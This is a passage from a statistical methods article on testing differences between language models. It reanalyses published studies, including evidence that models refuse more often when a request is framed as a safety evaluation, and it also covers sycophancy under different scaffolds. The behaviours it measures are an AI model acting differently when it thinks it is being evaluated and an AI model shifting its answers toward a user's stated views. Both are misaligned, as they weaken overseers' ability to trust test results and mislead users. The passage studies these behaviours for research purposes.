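As before, τ² is the variance of the true contrasts and v is the trial noise, which is p(1 − p) summed over a scenario's four cells and averaged over scenarios. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the false-positive rate at 5% and the power at 80%. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. The true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which raises S by about a third.

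In the invented data v is .79. If the rates came from 100 trials per cell, τ² is about .031, or a τ of 17.5 points. The formula then gives these numbers of scenarios:

| Target difference (points) | k = 20 | k = 100 | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| 5 | 221 | 122 | 97 |

The t-test needs about two more scenarios than the table shows, because the formula uses the normal distribution. Halving the target difference roughly quadruples the number of scenarios needed. If the number of scenarios is fixed, the experimenter can solve for the target difference instead. For example, eight scenarios with 100 trials per cell can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

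In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models' scores takes 969 questions, and he recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. The example assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of .5. The difference between the scores then has a variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 that Miller used, so the number of questions should be about 727.

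Going from 20 to 100 trials per cell cuts the scenarios needed for a 12.5-point target from 36 to 20, but raises the total number of trials from 2,880 to 8,000. Whether to do this depends on how much a scenario costs relative to a trial. If writing and checking a scenario costs as much as running c trials, the cheapest design uses k = √(c × v / 4τ²) trials per cell. In this example, k is about 25 if a scenario costs as much as 100 trials, and about 80 if it costs as much as 1,000.

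### Where the variances come from

The trial noise is easy to guess, since v cannot exceed 1 and falls as the rates approach 0% or 100%. Kaplan's drift instrument, which measures how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, shows how much the rates matter. It uses 30 questions to test for self-interest. With reasoning on, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the smallest change the instrument could detect was about 3 points. With reasoning off, the rate was about 85%, and the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 8 points.

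The variance of the true contrasts has to be estimated from a pilot study or earlier results, by subtracting v/k from the observed variance of the contrasts. Omitting the subtraction can badly overstate the variance. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated variance across problems of the gap between two models was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

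Wang calls the variation from sampling questions *data noise* and the variation from sampling answers *prediction noise*. Their variances add up to the total variance, as τ² and v/k do here. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise when comparing two models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, it was about a sixth as large as that from prediction noise when the two models came from the same training checkpoint. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per task would make the two standard errors equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

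The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All of these measurements concern correct answers, not a manipulation's effects. In the invented data the ratio is about one fifth, so τ² and v/k are equal at about 26 trials per cell.

A small pilot gives a poor estimate of τ². If the invented rates had come from 20 trials per cell, the estimate would have been zero, and the formula would have given a requirement of only four scenarios with 100 trials per cell. Even with 100 trials per cell in the pilot, the 95% interval for the variance of the contrasts is so wide that a 12.5-point target could require anywhere from 9 to 81 scenarios.

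Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large a pilot must be to predict the extra variation in a model's score when problems share a template. The standard deviation of the score grew from 2.7 to 9.2 points when 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from 10 templates instead of 100. In the middle 90% of cases, predictions of this growth were off by −38% to +20% with pilots of six source questions, and by −11% to +16% with pilots of 15. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources, with several problems from each. Earlier results on the same benchmark can serve as the pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted the typical spread for other systems about as well as results from ten.

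When scenarios come in families, the experimenter multiplies S by the design effect. With families of four and an ICC of .5, the 20 scenarios in the table increase to 50, or about 13 families. At the ICC of .74 that Qiu found for templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. The ICC of .74 describes one model's scores, so a study of effects needs the ICC of the contrasts.

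### Choosing the target difference

The pilot's difference of 12.5 points is too uncertain to use as the target, because its interval runs from −4 to 29. If the true difference is 6 points, a study planned for 12.5 will have less than a third of the scenarios it needs for 80% power.

The risk is greater when someone chose the effect because it was large. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dimensions of behaviour, self-interest fell by about 18 points after harmful fine-tuning. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dimensions with the clearest shifts, and on these self-interest fell by 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with a 12-point drop, and effects chosen for their size usually look somewhat smaller when measured again. A study designed for 80% power to detect an 18-point drop would have had only about 46% power to detect a 12-point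 drop.

A better target is the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which model to deploy. If the study cannot include enough scenarios to detect that difference, it is better to know before running it.

### Why interactions need more data than average effects

In a 2018 blog post, Andrew Gelman argued that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample size needed to estimate a main effect. The figure is the product of two factors of four.

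One factor of four comes from the standard errors. If the two models' effects are equally precise and independent, the standard error of their difference is twice that of their average, and halving it takes four times the data. The other factor of four comes from assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, since an effect half as large also takes four times the data to detect. That assumption is a guess about what researchers usually study. An interaction as large as the main effect would need 4 times the data, and one a tenth as large would need 400 times.

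The first assumption holds less well when both models are given the same scenarios. In the invented data, the two models' effects correlate at .51. At 100 trials per cell, the variance of the contrast is 1.4 times that of the average effect, so an interaction half the size of the average effect needs 5.6 times as many scenarios instead of 16 times as many. With one trial per cell, noise obscures most of the correlation and the factor rises to about 15. The factor can exceed 16 if scenarios that raise one model's rate tend to lower the other's.

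### Small evaluation sets

The sample-size formula and most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent observations is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works for small benchmarks by simulating models with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions.

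For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which still works near 0% and 100%. If a behaviour occurs in none of 20 independent trials, the usual interval, based on a normal approximation, has zero width, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. For two models answering the same questions, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a safe number of questions, while Wang regards the normal approximation as adequate above about 100.

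The t-test corrects the part of the shortfall caused by using 1.96 as the cut-off, but not the part caused by very uneven contrasts, which are common when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour never occurs, the contrasts and their standard error are all zero, which falsely suggests that the models are certain to respond identically. Even if the two models' rates match in every one of 30 scenarios, they could still differ in up to about 10% of the scenarios one might have written. A hierarchical Bayesian regression is the closest counterpart to the intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, although its result depends on the prior when there are few scenarios.

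### No significant difference is not evidence of similarity

An experimenter may want to show that two models respond alike, for instance that a new model is no more sensitive to threats than the old one. A non-significant interaction does not show this, because a small study will usually miss a real difference. In the invented data, the interaction had a p-value of .115, but the interval included both no difference and a difference of 29 points.

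Helzner (2026), in *Factorial Synthesis*, reports a more extreme case. The study measured how strongly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the option with the highest expected utility, and how this preference changed as the temperature rose (the temperature slope), in one task on insurance claims and another on gambles with unknown odds. The slope differed between tasks by about the same amount in both models, with a difference in differences of about −2. But the 90% interval ran from −88 to 79, while the four slopes were only between −4 and −48. Helzner concludes that the data are uninformative about the interaction, not that the interaction is small.

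### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The experimenter sets a bound, say 10 points, and assumes the true difference is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. The standard procedure uses two one-sided t-tests, one to test whether the difference is above −10 points and the other to test whether it is below +10. If both are significant at the .05 level, the experimenter can claim equivalence within 10 points. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, since the true difference can't be both below −10 and above +10.

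A 90% confidence interval gives the same result. If the whole interval lies within the bounds, both tests are significant. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

For the invented data, the 90% interval extends 1.89 standard errors on either side of 12.5, from about −1 to 26 points. The test against −10 is significant (p ≈ .007), but the test against +10 is not (p ≈ .64), so the data do not show equivalence within 10 points. They would show equivalence only with a bound of 26 points or more.

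A difference can be both significant and within the bounds. For example, with many scenarios, an estimate of 3 points with a standard error of 1 has a 90% interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. If the bound is 5 points, the models differ, but by less than the bound. If the interval includes zero and also extends past a bound, as in the invented data, the study shows neither that the models differ nor that they respond alike.

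Showing equivalence within a given bound takes slightly more data than detecting a difference as large as that bound. If the models' mean effects are exactly equal, replacing (1.96 + 0.84)² with (1.64 + 1.28)² in the sample-size formula gives the number of scenarios needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. For a bound of 10 points, that is 34 scenarios with 100 trials per cell, or 61 with 20 trials. If the mean effects differ by 3 points, the number needed with 100 trials per cell rises to about 49, because the true difference is closer to one of the equivalence limits.

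### Choosing the bounds

The bound has to be set before the data are collected, or an experimenter could always choose one just wide enough to show equivalence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set one in advance for testing methods that make a model cheaper to run. A judge model rated replies to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and the bound was 0.3 points. A version of a Qwen model that stored its weights in 4 bits was equivalent to the original within that bound, while a 3-bit version was not. Kaplan chose 0.3 because it was the resolution of the pilot and because it was smaller than any difference the judge had marked as noticeable. Only the second reason bears on whether a difference matters, because a study's resolution determines only whether it can test a given bound.

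The later drift instrument is less strict. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference when planning, but says it was not fixed before the measurements. For each comparison with no detectable change, the paper reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, and readers decide whether that range is small enough. This is more informative than reporting "no significant difference", but it lacks the error guarantee of a bound chosen in advance.

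When comparing two models, the equivalence bound should be well below the size of the effects. If the manipulation moves model A by 10 points and model B not at all, they would count as equivalent under a bound slightly above 10 points. Equivalence in points can also be too easy to show when scores are near a floor or ceiling. In the drift study, a model trained on three-quarters harmful medical advice was within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice, and both gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. The same two models differed by 30 points with reasoning switched off, so the equivalence was real but held only for the configuration tested.

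Equivalent means also don't show that the models respond alike in individual scenarios. With a τ of 17.5 points and a mean difference of zero, the models' true effects would differ by more than 10 points in over half of all scenarios. A claim that two models respond alike should therefore come with an estimate of τ or a plot of the contrasts.

A null test, which compares a model with itself, is a useful check. When Kaplan ran one on 40 versions of the models, the 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero in 2 cases, the number expected by chance. The earlier instrument added a second check, which generated text in a way that in theory leaves the model's output unchanged. This check exposed two software faults during development. An equivalence study can also run a null test against its own bounds. If the result of comparing model A with itself, using the planned number of trials, does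 not fall within those bounds, the study is too noisy to show that any two models are equivalent.

### Several models or manipulations

With several models, the first step is a joint test, such as the F test on per-scenario effects from the section on regression. With several manipulations and two models, the joint test is Hotelling's T², which tests whether all the mean contrasts are zero.

A significant joint test does not show which models differ, so pairwise tests have to follow, and with more than three models these need their own correction for multiple testing. The Bonferroni method divides .05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every test. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with .05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with .05 divided by one fewer, and so on,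 stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If three tests give p-values of .01, .02 and .04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm.

The correction also increases the number of scenarios needed. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold is about .001, and 80% power for a given pair takes a little over twice as many scenarios as a single test. An experimenter who cares about only one pair can avoid the correction by naming that pair in advance. Claiming that all the models respond alike needs no correction, because every pair has to pass its equivalence test, but one imprecise estimate is enough to leave the claim unsupported.

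Reporting only the most different pair exaggerates the difference even when the p-values are correct. Suppose ten models respond identically and each model's mean effect is estimated independently with a standard error of 6 points. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 18 points. An ordinary test of that pair, which ignores how it was chosen, would give a significant result more than half the time. Correcting for all 45 pairwise tests controls the false positive rate but does not shrink the estimated gap. Correcting the gap requires testing the chosen pair again on new scenarios, as Kaplan did for the chosen dimensions, or using a hierarchical regression that pulls all ten estimates toward their mean.

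## How firm are published differences between models?

Three studies gave several models the same scenarios under different conditions and directly tested the interaction between model and condition. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested whether models refuse more often when the prompt presents a request as part of an evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) varied the *scaffold*, the program that calls a model, often several times, and assembles its answer.

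| Study | Models | Scenarios | Trials per cell | How the interaction test handles scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnat and Davidson | 6 | 20 | 14 | Clustered standard errors |
| Gringras (sycophancy) | 5 | 500 | 1 | Clustered standard errors |
| Starace | 5 | 139 | 3 | Random intercept only |

### Evaluation framing and refusals

Burnat and Davidson wrote 20 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to harmless, each in two wordings. They introduced every request in three ways: as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user (deployment), and as a standalone request (neutral). They sampled seven replies for each wording and framing, one at a temperature of zero and six at higher temperatures, for a total of 840 per model. A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, classified each reply without seeing the framing.

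Their main comparison is between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The *base* version has only learned to continue text, while the *instruct* version has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| | Evaluation | Deployment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, instruct | 59.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Refusals, base | 25.7% | 36.4% | 25.7% |
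| Harmful compliance, instruct | 3.6% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Harmful compliance, base | 26.1% | 20.4% | 19.6% |

Evaluation framing raised the instruct model's refusal rate by 11.8 points compared with neutral framing (p = .001) and left the base model's rate unchanged (p = 1.000). These two p-values are almost as far apart as they can be, but the interaction is only borderline, at .481 in log-odds with a standard error of .246 (p = .050).

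The two models' separate effects have standard errors of .147 and .135. If the effects were independent, the standard error of their difference would be .200 and p would be about .016. The published standard error is larger, at .246, which implies that the two effects correlate at about −.5 across items. Evaluation framing tended to raise the instruct model's refusals most on the items where it raised the base model's least. Reconstructing the test from the two separate results as if they were independent would therefore overstate the evidence for a difference.

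The p-value of .050 also relies on the normal distribution. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives about .065, and Burnat and Davidson's bootstrap over items gives .062. Their percentile interval from the same resamples runs from .04 to 1.03, which excludes zero, but such intervals tend to be too narrow with few items. The choice of scale doesn't matter here because the base model's overall rate did not change. The evidence for a difference is moderate, and more items would settle whether there is one. Burnat and Davidson plan a study with 480 items, which would reduce the standard error to about .05 if those items vary as these 20 do.

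Testing more items would not separate the effect of the evaluation framing from the effect of its wording, because the same clause introduces every request. That clause mentions safety, and Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the instruct model may be reacting to the mention of safety rather than to being evaluated.

### Harmful compliance and the rare-event problem

For harmful compliance the interaction has the opposite sign, as one would expect if evaluation framing makes the instruct model more cautious. The estimate is −.988 with a standard error of .440. The p-value is .025 from the formula and .18 from the bootstrap.

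The gap arises because the instruct model rarely complied. Only 48 of its 840 replies were harmful. These came from 8 of the 20 items, and a single item accounted for 29 of them. About 36% of bootstrap resamples leave that item out, and with so few harmful replies left, the coefficient and its standard error become erratic. Burnat and Davidson dropped 26 of the 1,000 resamples because the regression could not be fitted.

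They treat .025 as the main result. In their view, a small fraction of nearly empty resamples inflates the bootstrap's test statistic, but the coefficient is stable. It was negative in 99.5% of resamples, with a median of −1.07.

This is a good reason to distrust the p-value of .18, but it does not make the p-value of .025 trustworthy. In 18% of the resamples, the statistic was at least as extreme as the original, which is more than a small fraction. The share of negative coefficients is not an independent check, because it has the same weakness as a percentile interval. The formula's standard error depends on the same handful of items. Replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution raises p from .025 to about .037, and even that treats all 20 items as informative. The paper tests four such interactions (two outcomes, each with two framings compared with neutral), and none would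 pass Holm's correction, whose first threshold is .0125.

Burnat and Davidson could have run a simpler test on the 20 interaction contrasts, the Wilcoxon test they used on each model's per-item effects. Even that test needs care when the behaviour is rare. The paper reports p = .024 for the instruct model, which complied less under evaluation than under deployment in six items and equally often in the other 14. With only six nonzero differences, an exact two-sided p-value cannot be below .031, so the reported value presumably comes from a normal approximation.

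### The Bayesian interval

Burnat and Davidson also fitted a Bayesian regression with a random intercept for each item. Its 95% interval for the refusal interaction is .39 to .94, while the clustered standard error gives an interval of 0 to .96. The Bayesian estimate is higher, at .67, partly because a random intercept changes what a log-odds coefficient measures. Its standard deviation is .141, little more than half the clustered standard error.

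They give two reasons why the interval is narrow. The regression assumes that the items are interchangeable draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than the clustered error makes. They also calculated the posterior with an approximation that understates its tails in small samples. Neither reason covers the missing random slopes. Without them, the interval leaves out how the interaction varies between items.

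In this dataset, the missing random slopes cannot be the main reason the published standard deviation for refusals is only .141. Treating every trial as independent also ignores variation in slopes, yet it gives a standard error of .26, and adding a random intercept would normally raise that figure on the log-odds scale. The approximation is a more likely cause. If all the other coefficients were known exactly, the instruct model's 280 evaluation trials would by themselves give standard errors of about .12 for refusals and .32 for harmful compliance, close to the published standard deviations of .141 and .327. An approximation that ignores the correlations between coefficients would produce values this small. The paper's posterior probability of nearly 1 therefore greatly overstates the certainty that the refusal interaction is positive.

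### A second judge

Burnat and Davidson ran the same test on four other instruct models and compared each with OLMo-3-Instruct, this time contrasting evaluation framing with deployment framing. They then had a second judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B, mark all the replies. The table gives the interactions in log-odds, with p-values in brackets.

| Model | Refusals (Qwen) | Harmful compliance (Qwen) | Unsafe content (Llama-Guard) |
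|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.79 (<.001) | 1.25 (.012) | 0.43 (.127) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.54 (.019) | 1.25 (.006) | 0.40 (.122) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.15 (<.001) | 1.49 (.013) | 0.49 (.036) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.48 (.025) | 0.74 (.174) | 0.10 (.634) |

With Qwen as the judge, three of the four differences in harmful compliance are significant. With Llama-Guard as the judge, only one is, and the estimates shrink by about two thirds or more, although they keep their signs. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the differences between model families depend on the judge.

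The two judges measured different things. Qwen flagged replies that gave harmful help, while Llama-Guard flagged replies with unsafe content, which sometimes included refusals that named the dangerous topic. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was .42 for OLMo-3-Instruct but at most .24 for the other models, including −.24 for Llama-3.1-70B. A third judge could not settle which of them is right unless the researcher first decides which behaviour the claim is about.

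About half of OLMo-3-Instruct's replies to the more harmful items were empty. Qwen's instructions count an empty reply as a refusal, while Llama-Guard marked 45% of empty replies as unsafe until Burnat and Davidson overrode those verdicts. Some of OLMo-3-Instruct's "refusals" may therefore be failures to answer.

Llama-Guard does not label refusals, so the first column has no comparable check. Of the four refusal differences, only those for Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B remain significant with a t distribution and Holm's correction.

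### Scaffolds and sycophancy

Gringras compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. In one, *map-reduce*, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. The sycophancy items are 500 multiple-choice opinion questions in which the user states views that favor one option. The table shows how often each model chose a different option.

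| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average effect is close to zero because the two large effects nearly cancel. A Wald test, which combines all the interaction coefficients into one statistic, gives a chi-squared of 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom, compared with an expected value of 12 if there were no interaction. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version of the analysis, gave 241.2. That figure included a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose sycophancy replies Gringras later excluded because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. The effects on Opus and Llama 4 are the same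 in both versions.

Gringras planned a mixed-effects regression with a random intercept for each item but instead used a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item. The Wald test therefore accounts for the models answering the same items. But it covers all three scaffolds and five models together, so it does not test the 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama 4 separately.

The published rates are enough to test that gap. Each cell has one reply per item, scored 0 or 1, so its standard deviation across items follows from the rate: .50 and .47 for Opus, .31 and .46 for Llama 4. The standard deviation of the interaction contrast cannot exceed the sum of these four values, 1.74, whatever the correlations between the answers. Dividing by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of at most 7.8 points, so the gap is at least 4.6 standard errors from zero. It remains significant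 after a Bonferroni correction for the 30 possible comparisons of two models under one scaffold.

If many items came from a few templates, the standard errors would need to be clustered by template, not just by item. If the four answers to an item were independent, the gap would be about nine standard errors, and the design effect would have to exceed 20 before the gap lost significance.

Unreadable answers cast more doubt on the size of Opus's effect. Gringras extracted the chosen option with a program, which avoids a judge's biases, but counted any answer the program could not read as a failure. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks, this happened in 0.3% of Opus's direct answers and 5.7% of its map-reduce answers. Excluding them reduces Opus's overall drop on these benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. If the unreadable answers were spread evenly, the sycophancy drop would be about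 15 points instead of 16.8. At the extreme, if all of the roughly 120 unreadable map-reduce answers were to sycophancy items, it would be about 7 points. The gap between Opus and Llama 4 would remain large in both cases.

The reversal is harder to interpret because map-reduce changes the question. The calls that answer sub-questions seldom include the answer options, though the final call does. The scaffold also narrowed the range of the models' rates, from 11%–49% under direct questioning to 30%–46% under map-reduce. Llama 4's rate was already low, so it could not fall much. Question format also matters. When Gringras put 70 of the sycophancy items to the models as open-ended questions and had a judge mark the replies, Opus's rate rose from 42% to 75%, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 57% to 60%.

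Gringras suggests that the sub-questions sometimes carry the user's opinions into the separate calls. This happened in 50% of Opus's map-reduce runs and 26% of Llama 4's. Across the five models, sycophancy tended to increase more where this happened more often (rank correlation .90). The reported p-value of .037 comes from an approximation that is unsuitable for five data points, and an exact test gives .083. The idea is plausible but untested, as Gringras acknowledges.

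### Scaffolds on GAIA

Starace tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The questions come from its two easier levels, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. Each model made three attempts at every question under three scaffolds. *ReAct* alternates reasoning with tool use, *planner-actor-rater* gives the model three roles in turn, and *planner-then-executor* has it write a full plan before acting. GAIA's official scorer checks answers against a key, without using a judge model.

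Anthropic's service returned an error code that its client library could not read, which spoiled 314 attempts, all by Claude models under the two planning scaffolds. The main analysis counts these attempts as wrong. The table shows the resulting Level 2 accuracy, with accuracy excluding these attempts in brackets.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
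| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression with fixed effects for scaffold, model, level, and the interaction between scaffold and model, and a random intercept for each question. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the regression's fit with and without the interaction terms gives a chi-squared of 83.0 with 8 degrees of freedom when faulty attempts count as wrong, and 122.2 when they are excluded. Restricting the data to questions that every model completed at least once under every scaffold gives 81.4. All three p-values are below .0001.

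The regression has no random slopes, but in this study omitting them can have only a limited effect on the results. With three trials per cell, the design effect for a contrast cannot exceed 3. Dividing the smallest chi-squared by 3 gives about 27, well above the cut-off of 15.5. The bound is rough, but the conclusion that scaffold effects differ between models looks safe.

The individual coefficients are much less stable. In the next table, the Opus row shows Opus's change from ReAct in log-odds, and the other rows show the difference between each model's change and Opus's.

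| | Planner-actor-rater, all attempts | Planner-actor-rater, faulty removed | Planner-then-executor, all attempts | Planner-then-executor, faulty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.29 |
| Sonnet | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| Haiku | −0.02 | −0.53 | −0.97 | −2.13 |
| Gemini | 0.01 | −0.77 | 1.02 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.21 | −1.00 | 0.38 | −0.80 |

Gemini gains significantly more than Opus from planner-then-executor when all attempts are included, but slightly less when the faulty attempts are excluded. Gemini's data are identical in both analyses, so the change comes entirely from Opus. At Level 1, the fault makes planner-then-executor appear to harm Opus, lowering its accuracy by 12.6 points when faulty attempts count as wrong. When they are excluded, planner-then-executor raises Opus's accuracy by 0.6 points.

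The version without faulty attempts, which Starace treats as the corrected one, probably errs in the other direction. The fault occurred after the evaluation software had trimmed earlier web requests from the conversation, which suggests that the faulty attempts were long ones at hard questions. Removing them would make the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The random intercept partly adjusts for this, but the raw percentages do not.

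Before collecting data, Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The paper rejects that prediction and concludes that Opus, the most capable Claude model, gains the most at Level 2. Without the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 27.9 points for Opus (interval 21 to 36) and 26.2 for Haiku (17 to 36). These results don't support the prediction, but they also don't show that Opus is more sensitive than Haiku.

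The gap between the best and worst scaffolds is also a poor basis for a test, because it can never be negative and its interval will nearly always exclude zero. Starace counts GPT-5.5's 5.8-point gap at Level 2 as borderline evidence of an effect because its interval excludes zero. But with this much noise, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points on average, and none of GPT-5.5's three pairwise differences is significant.

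Starace lists several other limits. ReAct had a different set of tools, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the scaffold with that of the tools. Only the two planning scaffolds can be compared without this problem. GAIA's validation answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The interaction regressions also fell slightly short of the software's strict convergence criterion, though Starace considers them usable. Starace does not list the missing random slopes or the missing interaction between scaffold and level as limits, although the scaffolds' effects clearly differ between the two levels.

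### Reversals of direction and differences of size

All three papers describe cases where the same change moves two models in opposite directions. Such a claim has to pass the Gail–Simon test, in which the weaker of the two effects decides the result; a significant interaction alone is not enough.

The next table applies this to one comparison from each study. The third column is based on the least favourable correlation between the two models' effects. The last column gives the one-sided p-value for the weaker effect, using the same worst case for Gringras's data.

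| Comparison | Effects (points) | Difference, in standard errors (at least) | p for a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 instruct and base: refusals, evaluation against deployment | +4.3 and −10.7 | 2.4 | .10 |
| Opus 4.6 and Llama 4: resisting sycophancy, map-reduce against direct | −16.8 and +18.8 | 4.6 | <.001 |
| Gemini and Haiku: GAIA Level 2, planner-then-executor against planner-actor-rater | +10.9 and −20.2 | 3.8 | .002 |

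Burnat and Davidson describe the first row as an inversion caused by training. The data support a difference between the two versions of OLMo-3, and more clearly than the evaluation-against-neutral comparison did. But the instruct model's 4.3-point rise could easily be chance, so that model may only have lost the base model's tendency to refuse more under deployment. The evidence for a reversal is better for harmful compliance, where evaluation framing lowered the instruct model's rate by 3.6 points and raised the base model's by 5.7. Item-level tests support both changes, with one-sided p-values of about .02 and .03. The clustered regression gives .09 for the instruct model, whose change comes from only six items.

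The reversal between Opus and Llama 4 is the firmest of the three, and only an extreme concentration of unreadable answers would put it in doubt. The reversal between Gemini and Haiku has the advantage that both scaffolds used the same tools. But it is the most striking of 30 estimates (five models, three pairs of scaffolds and two levels), and correcting for that raises its p-value to about .07. The 31-point difference between the two models remains significant after a similar correction.

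An established reversal, in which the manipulation helps one model and hurts the other, holds on every outcome scale, but a difference in the size of the effects may not. With faulty attempts counted as wrong, planner-actor-rater raised Opus's accuracy on Level 2 from 56% to 70% and GPT-5.5's from 76% to 78%. Opus gained more in both percentage points and log-odds, but because the two models' accuracy ranges do not overlap, GPT-5.5 could have the larger gain on another scale.

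Reversals also make averages more misleading. If two models respond in the same direction but to different degrees, their average at least has the right sign. In Gringras's study, a scaffold that adds a critic to check the model's answer changed the average score over four benchmarks by only −0.8 points, which passed an equivalence test with bounds of ±2. But it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8, and each change is about three standard errors from zero even if one ignores the pairing of items.
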